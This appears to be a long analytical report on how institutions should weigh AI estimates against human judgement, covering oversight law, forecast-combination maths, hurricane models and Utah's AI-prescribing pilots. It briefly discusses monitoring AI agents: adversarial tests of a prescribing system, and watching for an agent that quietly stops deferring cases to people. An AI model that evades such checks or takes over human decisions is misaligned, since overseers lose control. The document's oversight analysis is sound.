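One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) point out that a person may also be there to take responsibility, protect someone's dignity or slow a process down. They share many of Green's doubts, but want lawmakers to state what the person is for and provide what that role requires. A judge who can't check an economist's code can still be accountable for the order she signs. That accountability is a good reason to keep her involved, but it doesn't make the economist's estimate more accurate.

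Johann Laux (2023) offers another reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, but thinks institutions can guard against both, as democracies do with other officials. They can require overseers to give reasons, limit their terms, have several people decide together and let others review the result. Skitka's results with two-person crews suggest that adding people is not enough by itself, although those crews worked side by side rather than independently.

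The evidence from courts mostly supports Green on the narrower point. In Wisconsin, the judge did not make better decisions with the score than without it, and in the mid-Atlantic city most overrides did harm. But some judges' overrides there helped, so Green's demand for evidence seems better justified than a general presumption that oversight fails.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known oversight requirement, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article explicitly names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces, two competent people must separately confirm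 a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones it to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after training on it but still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't require a trial showing that those people catch errors, which is the evidence Green asks for.

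The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. An AI system that a judge used to estimate a merger's effects might therefore qualify. A system that a company's economist used to make the same estimate probably would not, because the economist works for a party, not the court. Most estimates that regulators use to write rules also seem to fall outside the list, so Article 14 will often not apply to the analyses that institutions are most likely to receive.

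## How much weight a model's estimate should get

The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk AI system, but it doesn't specify when they should. Philosophers have long debated the more general question of what a person should do with her own opinion once she knows that someone else judges the subject better. An institution can calculate part of the answer if it knows how far off the model and its own experts have been in similar cases, and how often they err in the same direction. The rest depends on matters other than accuracy, such as whether people can contest the decision.

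### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the idea of preemption to explain authority over actions. A driver who obeys a red light lets it replace her own view of whether the road is clear, rather than weighing one against the other. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to beliefs in a 2012 book. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes her central claim that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons and "is not simply added to them". On her account, the justification is that the person will do better by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself.

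In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an accurate AI system should qualify too. McMyler objects that authority in Raz's sense is a power people exercise by doing something, such as giving an order, and that holding a belief is not enough to exercise it. He may be right about the concept, but an official who has a model's estimate mainly needs to know whether it is more accurate than her own.

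The simplest case for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lange traces to Raz and Zagzebski. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a merger will raise prices in 80 cases out of 100, and an official does so in 65. She follows the model except in ten cases where she feels sure it is wrong. If the model is as accurate in those ten as in the rest, it is right in eight of them, and her overrides lower the number of correct predictions from 80 to 74. Overriding the model improves her accuracy only if she can pick out cases where it is wrong more often than right.

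Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* offers a better argument based on the risk of counting evidence twice. Suppose an AI agent has read the companies' bidding records and puts the chance of a price rise at 70 percent. An official reads the same records, finds them alarming and raises the figure to 80 percent. She has counted the records twice, because the agent had already used them to reach 70 percent. She could check the agent's log to see which documents it had read.

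Grundmann limits his argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence supports several equally reasonable answers. Merger estimates often don't meet the last condition. For example, two demand curves may fit the same sales data, and a judge who prefers one of them isn't necessarily counting anything twice.

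He also argues that a layperson should not reject an expert's claim merely because it sounds absurd, since surprising claims are sometimes true. Rejecting it requires an independent reason, such as disagreement among other experts or a logical mistake. By this standard, an official who receives a predicted price rise of 400 percent should look for an error in the units or ask for a second analysis, not just lower the number until it feels right.

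The rival position, called the total evidence view, treats an expert's verdict as a weighty reason that joins a person's other reasons. Lange defends it for AI. He thinks a good track record can lead users to assume that a system has already considered everything they know. And if a system returns only an answer, users who have set aside their own reasons are left with none. He would have them withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

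- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable. A model tested on groceries might fail for adhesives that builders buy.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, the user defers. Lange's rule is therefore closer to preemption than its name suggests, and Grundmann's version of preemption makes an exception for evidence the expert lacks. In most practical cases, an official would do the same thing under either rule. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with them works as a general policy.

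Lange's third ground would come up in almost every merger trial because each side brings an economist, and the judge would have to decide who counts as comparably reliable. He also expects few current AI systems to qualify as authorities, although some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. He requires sustained accuracy in the domain, so hardly any system that answers what-if questions would qualify. An estimate that doesn't deserve full deference may still deserve some weight, but his four grounds don't establish how much.

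### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives the standard example of evidence that a model lacks. A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, it would be unreasonable to keep that estimate.

The broken leg is a good reason for an override because it is almost certainly true, its effect is large and obvious, and it is too rare for the formula to include. A signed contract that will put a new adhesive brand in every large hardware chain next month would be nearly as good a reason. A judge's sense that the market is dynamic would be a much weaker one, because it may come from facts the model already includes and nobody could say how far it should move the estimate. Meehl wrote in 1957 that when a formula and an expert disagree, people should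 follow the expert if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. The bail judges whose overrides mostly made outcomes worse had presumably mistaken many ordinary cases for exceptions this clear.

An AI agent can often rerun its analysis in minutes, so an official with a new fact, such as a contract, is better off giving it to the agent and asking for a new estimate, as Lange also suggests, than overriding the old one. She should still check the size of the change, because the models tested on FreeCiv often got it wrong.

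### The best weight for a human expert

An expert who disagrees with a model but has no broken leg to point to may still improve the estimate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits John Bates and Clive Granger with working out the best weights in 1969. Suppose that neither the model nor the expert tends to be too high or too low. Let a be the typical size of the model's error, h the typical size of the expert's, and r the correlation between the two errors. A correlation of 0 means that the model's error gives no clue to the expert's, and a correlation near 1 means that they nearly always miss together. If the expert gets weight w and the model gets the rest, the average squared error of the combination is

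(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

This is smallest when

w = (a² − rah) ÷ (a² + h² − 2rah)

Suppose the model's estimate of a merger's price effect is typically off by 3 percentage points and the expert's by 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The best weight for the expert's estimate is then (9 − 4.5) ÷ (9 + 25 − 9), or 0.18, and the model's gets the remaining 0.82. If the model predicts a price rise of 9 percent and the expert predicts 4 percent, the combined estimate is 0.82 × 9 + 0.18 × 4, or 8.1 percent. Its typical error is 2.86 points, compared with 3 for the model alone.

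| Correlation between errors | Expert's best weight | Typical error with that weight | Typical error of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.57 | 2.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 2.86 | 3.28 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.61 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.81 |

The expert's estimate adds nothing once the correlation reaches a ÷ h, which here is 0.6. Above that point the formula gives the expert a negative weight, which would move the combined estimate away from the expert's. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that highly correlated forecasts are likely to produce negative weights unless the analyst rules them out. Using a negative weight safely would require knowing the correlation precisely, so the table uses a weight of zero instead.

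When a model is more accurate than an expert, an institution should replace her view with the model's if she mostly repeats the model's mistakes. If her mistakes are different, her view should still count. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of forecasters, where a weak member with unrelated errors can add more than a strong one who duplicates the others.

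The gain is small, though, and a committee could easily lose it by giving the expert too much weight. At a correlation of 0.3, giving her any weight up to 0.36 beats using the model alone, but an even split, which might seem fair, does worse.

Combining an AI forecast with a market or human forecast improved accuracy in some tests and reduced it in others. *ForecastGym* (2026) mixed the average forecast of four language models with prediction-market prices. The market alone had a Brier score of 0.176, which worsened to 0.179 when the models got 20 percent of the weight and to 0.189 when they got 50 percent. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the market was more accurate than the AI system on questions from heavily traded markets, but the best-fitting combination gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either. On another set of questions, where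 the AI was more accurate than the market, adding the market price made the AI's forecasts worse. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model's alone.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that neither source is biased. Suppose the model's predictions also have an uncorrected bias and run 4 points too high on average. Its typical error becomes √(3² + 4²), or 5 points, the same as the expert's, and the best weight for her estimate rises from 0.18 to 0.5. An institution that knows about the bias should subtract it before combining the estimates. It should first check that the bias is real, because a record made up only of mergers that agencies allowed can make an unbiased model's predictions look too high.

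An institution also has to know how large the errors are. For a counterfactual, it must estimate this from similar cases, such as completed mergers. If there are few such cases, the estimated weights can be badly wrong, and the correlation between errors is especially hard to estimate. *Forecast combinations* reports that methods that ignore correlations have done better than methods that estimate them, and that simple averages often beat more refined weights.

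In the example, ignoring the correlation gives the expert a weight of 0.26. This does little harm if the true correlation is 0.3, since the typical error is 2.89 points instead of 2.86. But if the true correlation is 0.6, the typical error is 3.18 points, which is worse than using the model alone. A simple average is a good choice only when the sources are about equally accurate. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging beats the model alone if the expert's typical error is below about 4.4 points.

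New conditions can reverse the weights. Suppose a merger would create a monopoly unlike anything in the model's data, so the model's typical error rises to 8 points while the expert's stays at 5. With the correlation still at 0.3, the best weight for her estimate rises to 0.8. But she may never have seen such a monopoly either, and her error could grow just as much. Institutions should therefore distrust the old weights in a new situation, but give people more weight only if they have some particular knowledge of it.

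Many institutions will have no usable record for either source. They can still work out whether the disagreement affects what they should do.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless merger would cost $20 million, and wrongly allowing a harmful one would cost $80 million. If p is the probability that the merger is harmful, the expected cost of blocking it is 20 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of allowing it is 80 × p. Blocking is cheaper when

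p > 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.2

A court that asks whether harm is more likely than not uses a threshold of 0.5, which would minimise expected costs if both mistakes were equally costly. The threshold determines which disagreements matter:

| Model's probability of harm | Expert's probability of harm | Decision at a threshold of 0.2 | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.15 | Model: block. Expert: allow | Both: allow |
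| 0.60 | 0.30 | Both: block | Model: block. Expert: allow |

Even a large disagreement between two estimates needs to be resolved only if the institution's threshold lies between them. An agency with a threshold of 0.2 doesn't need to choose between estimates of 0.60 and 0.30, because both exceed it, but a court with a threshold of 0.5 does. If the estimates are 0.35 and 0.15, only the agency needs to choose.

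The exact weight may not matter even when the sources point to different decisions. With the threshold at 0.2, the model's estimate at 0.35 and the expert's at 0.15, the weighted average would favour allowing the merger only if the agency gave the expert more than three-quarters of the weight. The agency could skip the formula unless it thought her much more reliable than the model.

The two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the model's 0.35 is right, allowing the merger has an expected cost of $28 million, compared with $13 million for blocking it. If the expert's 0.15 is right, blocking the merger has an expected cost of $17 million, compared with $12 million for allowing it. An agency that can't tell which source is better should therefore lean towards blocking.

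Some decisions have no threshold. A bank's capital requirement, for example, can rise or fall with every change in estimated losses, so the weight given to a model's estimate always matters. This makes the work of finding good weights easier to justify.

### Reasons to hold back from an accurate model

An institution may know that its most accurate source is a model and still hesitate to adopt the model's estimate. The usual reasons for hesitating justify quite different responses.

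A model's estimates can hide value choices. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that a simulation can turn a political question into a technical one, which moves authority from accountable policymakers to the modelling team and whoever commissioned the work. By the time an output reaches a legislature or a rulemaking, the choice of scenarios, outcomes and groups is largely invisible.

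Suppose a model predicts that one insulation subsidy would save households $100 million a year, nearly all of it for homeowners, while another would save $80 million, half of it for renters. A minister can accept both figures and choose the second subsidy. If the report gives only the totals, she may not realise that she has a choice. Reporting only totals hides a value judgement about who should benefit. That is a reason to ask for more outputs and decide the priorities openly, but it doesn't make the $100 million estimate less accurate.

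Selective reporting, by contrast, is a problem of accuracy. Suppose twenty reasonable versions of a merger model have independent, normally distributed errors around the true effect, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A party that reports only the highest result will overstate the effect by about 5.6 points on average. An opponent who can afford only five versions and reports the lowest will understate it by about 3.5 points on average. A judge who averages the two results will still be about 1 point too high on average, which favours the party that ran more versions.

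AI agents make it easy for both sides to run many versions of a model and report the most favorable result. This may shrink the advantage of a side that could otherwise run more versions, but it pushes the two reported figures further apart. Discounting every party's estimate by a fixed amount would penalize a party that ran one version and reported it honestly. It seems better to require each party to log every run, or to have both sides agree on the versions before anyone runs them.

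A different problem arises when many institutions rely on the same model, because they all make the same errors. Suppose ten regulators each use their own model, with independent errors of typically 5 points. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the average of their errors is typically only 1.6 points (5 ÷ √10). If they all switch to one model with a typical error of 3 points, each regulator becomes more accurate, but the average of their errors rises to typically 3 points because the errors no longer offset each other.

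Whether institutions should all use the same model depends on how their mistakes combine. If regulators are handling separate mergers, the accuracy of each decision probably matters most. But if ten banks use one model to estimate recession losses, they could all run short of capital in the same recession, so a supervisor might reasonably accept somewhat less accurate estimates to have the banks use different models.

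A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same model. Averaging two systems that each have a typical error of 3 points lowers the error to 2.12 if their mistakes are independent, but only to 2.92 if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.9. In *ForecastGym*, the average of four language models only matched the best of them. An official who checks one AI product against another should find out whether both run on the same model.

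Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose the ability to notice when an AI is wrong. Some evidence from medicine supports this. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid. Afterwards, when the doctors worked without the aid, they found them in 22 percent. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

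Lange thinks the total evidence view helps prevent loss of skill because it keeps experts involved in each judgement. But when officials stay in practice by mixing their own estimates with a good model's, they make the estimates used in real cases less accurate. An agency could instead have its economists write their own estimates for a sample of cases before they see the AI's, and score both wherever the answer later becomes known. This would preserve the economists' skill and provide the data for the weighting formula, which uses the size of each source's errors and the correlation between them.

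The last reason is the right to contest a decision. Luo and colleagues point out that US legal remedies for discrimination require a traceable decision by an identifiable actor, which a simulation with undisclosed design choices may not provide. Contesting a decision can also improve accuracy, because a model with a small typical error is still far off in some cases, and the person affected may be the one who knows why. Even when the estimate is correct, someone who loses a benefit because of it can fairly ask for the reasons and a chance to answer them.

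If a supplier won't disclose enough for people to challenge a model's estimates, the institution may have to use a less accurate model that people can examine. This is easy to accept when the typical error rises from 3 points to 3.5, but much harder when it rises from 3 to 8, because the extra mistakes would also harm the people whom the right to challenge protects.

### Three preconditions and the cost of refusing

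Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using language models to simulate whole populations. They worry about misuse as well as error. For example, a simulation of immigrants could help a government improve services for them or find the most effective way to deport them.

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalized populations as neutral technical outputs.** Past data on such groups partly reflect discriminatory policies, so a simulation that matches the data may still be wrong about the people. A simulation that breaks results down by race, income or immigration status should not play a significant role in policy unless its developers test it against what community members report, gather calibration data with them, and disclose which differences within the group it cannot capture.
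- **Do not simulate populations without their participation.** People from the group should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. They should later receive the results in plain language, with a formal opportunity to contest how officials interpret them.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions it should not control the validation, and affected people need a defined way to challenge its use.

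They also ask developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation, who should interpret it, and where it has succeeded or failed in use.

One reply is that refusing a better estimate also harms people. Lange makes the general point that irrational scepticism can lead institutions to reject better judgements in favour of less reliable human ones. Luo and colleagues give planning for emergencies at large events as a promising use of simulation. Suppose a simulation picks the safer of two evacuation plans 80 percent of the time, planners working without it do so 65 percent of the time, and the worse plan would lead to ten more deaths in an emergency. Setting the simulation aside would then lead to an average of 1.5 more deaths per emergency (0.15 × 10). Delaying its use for six months of consultation could still be worthwhile, despite this risk, if the consultation would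 improve the simulation and an emergency in that period is unlikely.

The reply is weak against the accountability precondition, because naming the people responsible and separating validation from commissioning would rarely cause long delays. Both would also help catch selective reporting. Participation takes more time, so it seems reasonable to expect more of it for a permanent benefit rule than for a decision due next week.

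The precondition about marginalized groups is the hardest to assess. Where developers can't meet its conditions, Luo and colleagues would limit the simulation to other populations and state the gap prominently in the policy record. But officials still have to make decisions about the excluded group, and they may fall back on their own impressions, which are also unvalidated and may contain the same stereotypes. Luo and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that an imperfect output can gain authority once it enters the policy record and become the baseline for later models. An official's guess is less likely to do that.

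They also say that developers should treat any divergence between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That goes too far, because people can misjudge what they or their neighbours would do under a policy they have never experienced. A divergence is a good reason to investigate. If time allows, a small trial of the policy could show which account is more accurate.

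## How to adjust deference as AI systems improve and change

How much weight an institution should give a model's analyses depends on the model's typical error, which the institution can learn only from a record of past cases. AI suppliers often replace their systems before such a record exists. The institution therefore needs to know how many cases are enough to estimate that error, and how much of an old record still applies after an update.

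### How many cases a track record needs

To compare two forecasters who answered the same questions, an analyst subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and averages the differences. The number of questions needed to detect a true gap of size d is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. In January 2026 the best AI systems trailed superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.017. If s is 0.2, detecting a gap of that size takes 7.84 × 0.04 ÷ 0.000289, or about 1,085 resolved questions.

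The 0.2 is probably a cautious assumption. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on 1,417 questions, and its margins of error imply values between about 0.10 and 0.20.

| Gap to detect | Questions needed if s = 0.1 | Questions needed if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.017 | 271 | 1,085 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 125 |

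Liptay and colleagues say their questions can detect a gap of 0.004. That seems optimistic, because 1,417 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 0.007 or more, even with s at 0.1.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) can build a record of this size quickly. In 2025 it issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms and 298 for the eastern Pacific (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). Two such years would produce 1,076 forecasts. The number the NHC needs will differ, because it scores storm tracks in nautical miles. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to share errors. With 18 forecasts per storm and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors (an invented figure), 240 forecasts carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. A few seasons should still reveal any large difference.

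Merger courts decide too few cases to accumulate 1,085 in any practical time. Rafkin and Kuykendall found 18 decisions of the kind they studied over a 14-year period, and at that rate 1,085 would take more than 800 years. In many of those cases, the court would also block the merger, leaving no outcome to score.

Pooling cases across institutions would help to a limited extent. The 101 consumer-goods mergers that Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated would be enough to detect a Brier gap of about 0.056 if s is 0.2, which could distinguish a good system from a poor one but not from another good one. Competition agencies would have to ask the same question in every case, such as how likely prices are to rise by more than 5 percent within two years, and measure prices in the same way. They would also have to submit every estimate before the outcome is known and record which version of the system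 produced it. Even then, a system with a good average score could do well on groceries and badly on airlines.

### A case with fast feedback

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right. A warning doesn't change a storm's course, so forecasters can check every forecast against what the storm did, whatever people decided to do about it.

Traditional weather models solve equations for the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and run much faster. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The National Hurricane Center used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time that year, including one it developed with Google DeepMind. It tested them with partners first, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with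 NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

After each season, the NHC compares its forecasts with a reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. It compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, and reports their skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline for storm track forecasts is a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour position forecasts were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72 percent, meaning their average error was 72 percent smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline's must have been about 190 nautical miles.

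| 2025 season | DeepMind's model compared with the official forecast |
|---|---|
| Atlantic, track | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead |
| Atlantic, wind speed | Worse at 12 and 96 hours, about equal otherwise |
| Eastern Pacific, track | Better from 48 to 120 hours ahead |

Hogsett says in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but Cangialosi and colleagues show that this was not true of storm tracks in 2025. Their comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Forecasters could also consult the model while preparing the official forecast, which therefore probably included some of the model's information.

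The model's lead appears to have continued. Through September 6, 2026, its track errors in the Atlantic and Pacific were the smallest of any publicly available model and smaller than those of the NHC's own forecasts, according to figures from a former NHC branch chief in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The NHC published its official 2025 figures in March 2026, so its 2026 figures are probably some months away.

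Because the results from two seasons agree, it seems reasonable for forecasters to start from DeepMind's track and record a reason for moving far from it. They should still use other models, as the NHC planned to do throughout the 2026 season, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*. National Weather Service material explains that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, so combining them should help.

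Forecasters still decide how to combine the models, when to issue warnings and how to explain the risk. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts also detected more cases of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, than the models did. However, DeepMind's model was available only in the last of those seasons. The official track forecasts also changed less from one update to the next than those of several leading models. A model that is slightly more accurate on average can still be hard to use for planning an evacuation if its predicted landfall moves every six hours.

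### When the supplier changes the model

An AI system's track record is evidence about the version and setup that were tested. Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in an otherwise identical setup, and the Brier score, where lower is better, improved by 0.009. The best choice of model also depended on the setup. When the agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143. When both received the same research summaries and a simple prompt, Opus scored 0.153 and Gemini scored 0.141. An agency that chose Opus for its results as a researcher but then supplied the documents itself would have picked the weaker model for that setup.

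An update can also make an AI system much less reliable. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tested hypotheses with a target false positive rate of 10 percent. In a merger case, a false positive would be a finding that the merger raises prices when it doesn't. The agent's estimated false positive rate on one benchmark was 8.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model from the same company.

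Testing every new version reduces this danger, but the chance that a faulty version passes grows as more are tested. If each faulty version has a 5 percent chance of passing, and developers propose 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Sun and colleagues propose continual validation, a method that requires stronger evidence for each successive update. Evaluators freeze the new version and run it on newly simulated data that contain no real effect. They adopt it only if they can show that its false positive rate is below a limit in every simulated scenario. They divide a fixed allowance for mistaken adoptions among the updates, so that the second gets a quarter of the first's share, the third gets a ninth, and so on. The chance of ever adopting a version that exceeds the limit therefore stays below 0.5 percent, however many updates there are.

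Continual validation was tested on two AI analysts with a target false positive rate of 5 percent. One judged whether a drug product was equivalent to a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Without any checks, false positive rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent. Adopting each version that seemed better at finding real effects raised the shopping app analyst's rate to 81.7 percent. Continual validation kept both analysts at or below 4.5 percent, and they still had 82 and 96 percent of the power to detect real effects that the best valid updates achieved.

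### Fixing the permitted analyses in advance

An institution can replace its AI model without running new simulations if it fixes the list of permitted analyses beforehand and has ordinary code compute each result. Evaluators then test a rule that reports an effect whenever any analysis on the list finds one. No model choosing from the list can have a higher false positive rate than this rule, so the rule's rate is an upper limit for the new model too.

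Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two tests for a drug trial. The worst-case rule passed validation with an upper bound of 4.1 percent. They tried three ways of choosing between the tests, including always using whichever test found an effect, and none had a false positive rate above 3.4 percent.

Setting only the rule for choosing in advance isn't enough. In another example, two tests each had a false positive rate of 4 percent, but using a prewritten rule to choose between them based on the trial's own data gave a false positive rate of 5.5 percent.

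This approach is also much cheaper. A full run of the drug-equivalence agent cost about $1.50, so running it on the 500,000 simulated studies in one scenario would have cost about $750,000.

For mergers, an agency could permit three demand curves and one method of estimating costs, then simulate markets in which a merger would not raise prices. An AI agent could choose among the permitted models, and the agency could replace the agent without repeating the simulations. The guarantee would limit only how often the agent wrongly predicted a price rise in markets like the simulated ones, not how often it missed a harmful merger or how far it misjudged a price rise. It would also apply to only one run per case, because rerunning an agent until it finds harm is a different procedure.

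The drug-equivalence agent could also defer a case to a human, and a deferral never counted as a false positive. Sun and colleagues found that different models chose quite different analyses from the same options and data. A new model might also defer far more or far fewer cases without affecting the guarantee, so an agency should monitor the deferral rate separately. A sudden fall could mean that the agent is deciding cases it used to leave to people.

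An agency can measure accuracy after an update by running the new version on old cases. Liptay and colleagues gave their agents an archive of web pages saved before the outcomes were known, so later versions could answer the same questions with the same information. A competition agency could keep a similar archive for each completed merger. This test works only if the model finished training before the outcome became public. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events when answering questions about late 2025.

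### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review as evidence accumulates, in pilots that let AI systems prescribe a limited range of medicines. One company, Nolla Health, can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages, starting with a doctor approving every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pilots of this type differently, with stricter approval at first but less frequent review later. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the rules for another company, Legion.

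| | Approval in advance | Review afterwards | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, as announced | First 100 patients | Daily, in a stage covering 500 patients | Weekly |
| State's general account | Every case, by two doctors, until agreement reaches 95% with no missed safety exclusions | Weekly | Monthly, at least 10% of cases |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% | Next 1,000 requests, with 99% agreement | Continuing |

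These thresholds allow more error than they may appear to. A system that truly agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding 98 percent in a sample of 250 cases. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If none of the first 500 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent. Sampling also finds problems slowly. If 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and doctors check 20 a month, they have an 18 percent chance of seeing a wrong one in a given month.

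Agreement isn't the same as accuracy either, especially if the doctor sees the AI's recommendation first. Suppose two doctors working independently agree on 96 percent of cases because each makes occasional mistakes. Even a system that was always right would agree with either of them only about 98 percent of the time. If a system had a 99 percent agreement rate, some of that agreement would come from doctors deferring to it.

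Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has two features worth copying. First, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports to give agreement rates for refusals as well as approvals. A review limited to approvals would miss an AI that wrongly refused many patients. Second, the state changed the rule for moving to the next stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record on one group can't loosen review of another.

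Early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. An outside test found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to mislead the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. It also says that an independent evaluation, which critics had requested, had begun. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

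An agency could use much of this design for counterfactual estimates. It could restrict an AI agent to approved methods, exclude unusual markets, keep separate records for each type of case, and have economists write their own estimates before they see the agent's. But most agencies would need years to reach even 100 cases, and agreement with economists would not show that the agent's estimates are right. Testing the agent on archived cases with known outcomes could partly solve both problems. Deliberate attempts to mislead the agent also matter more in a merger case than in a clinic, because the companies that supply the data have a large financial interest in the answer.

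### Keeping records that someone can score

The NHC keeps and scores its original forecasts even when it issues a special update between scheduled ones. An institution can do the same with AI estimates by saving the AI's answer, the official's own estimate and the final figure before it makes a decision. It should store the model version, prompt and log with them.

With these records, an institution can score overrides whenever an outcome appears. Consider three invented mergers that went ahead:

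| Merger | AI's forecast price rise | Official's final forecast | Actual rise | AI's squared error | Final squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8% | 5% | 6% | 4 | 1 |
| F | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 | 0 |
| G | 3% | 7% | 2% | 1 | 25 |

The official improved two of the three forecasts but raised the average squared error from 2 to 8.7, so counting successful overrides would have been misleading. A large override like the one for merger G deserves a second opinion before the decision.

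Blocked mergers can also help test a system. An estimate of a merger's effect is the difference between two price forecasts, one with the merger and one without it. An agency that asks for both forecasts, not just the difference, can score one of them whether the merger is blocked or goes ahead. A system that forecasts ordinary prices badly probably shouldn't get much weight on a merger's effect, though one that forecasts them well may still get the effect wrong.

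Repeated runs are cheap and can improve accuracy. In the study by Liptay and colleagues, averaging the forecasts of four agents gave a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent, which cost $0.55 a question. Repeated runs also expose unstable answers. When one agent answered 200 difficult questions eight times each, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

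Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. All eight runs were on the wrong side of 50 percent on 89 of the same 200 questions, and all eight were on the right side on only 36. The researchers had chosen questions that another model found hard, so these figures exaggerate the problem, and some of the outcomes may have been unlikely. Still, an official should get a second opinion from a different model, and decide how to combine the answers before seeing them.

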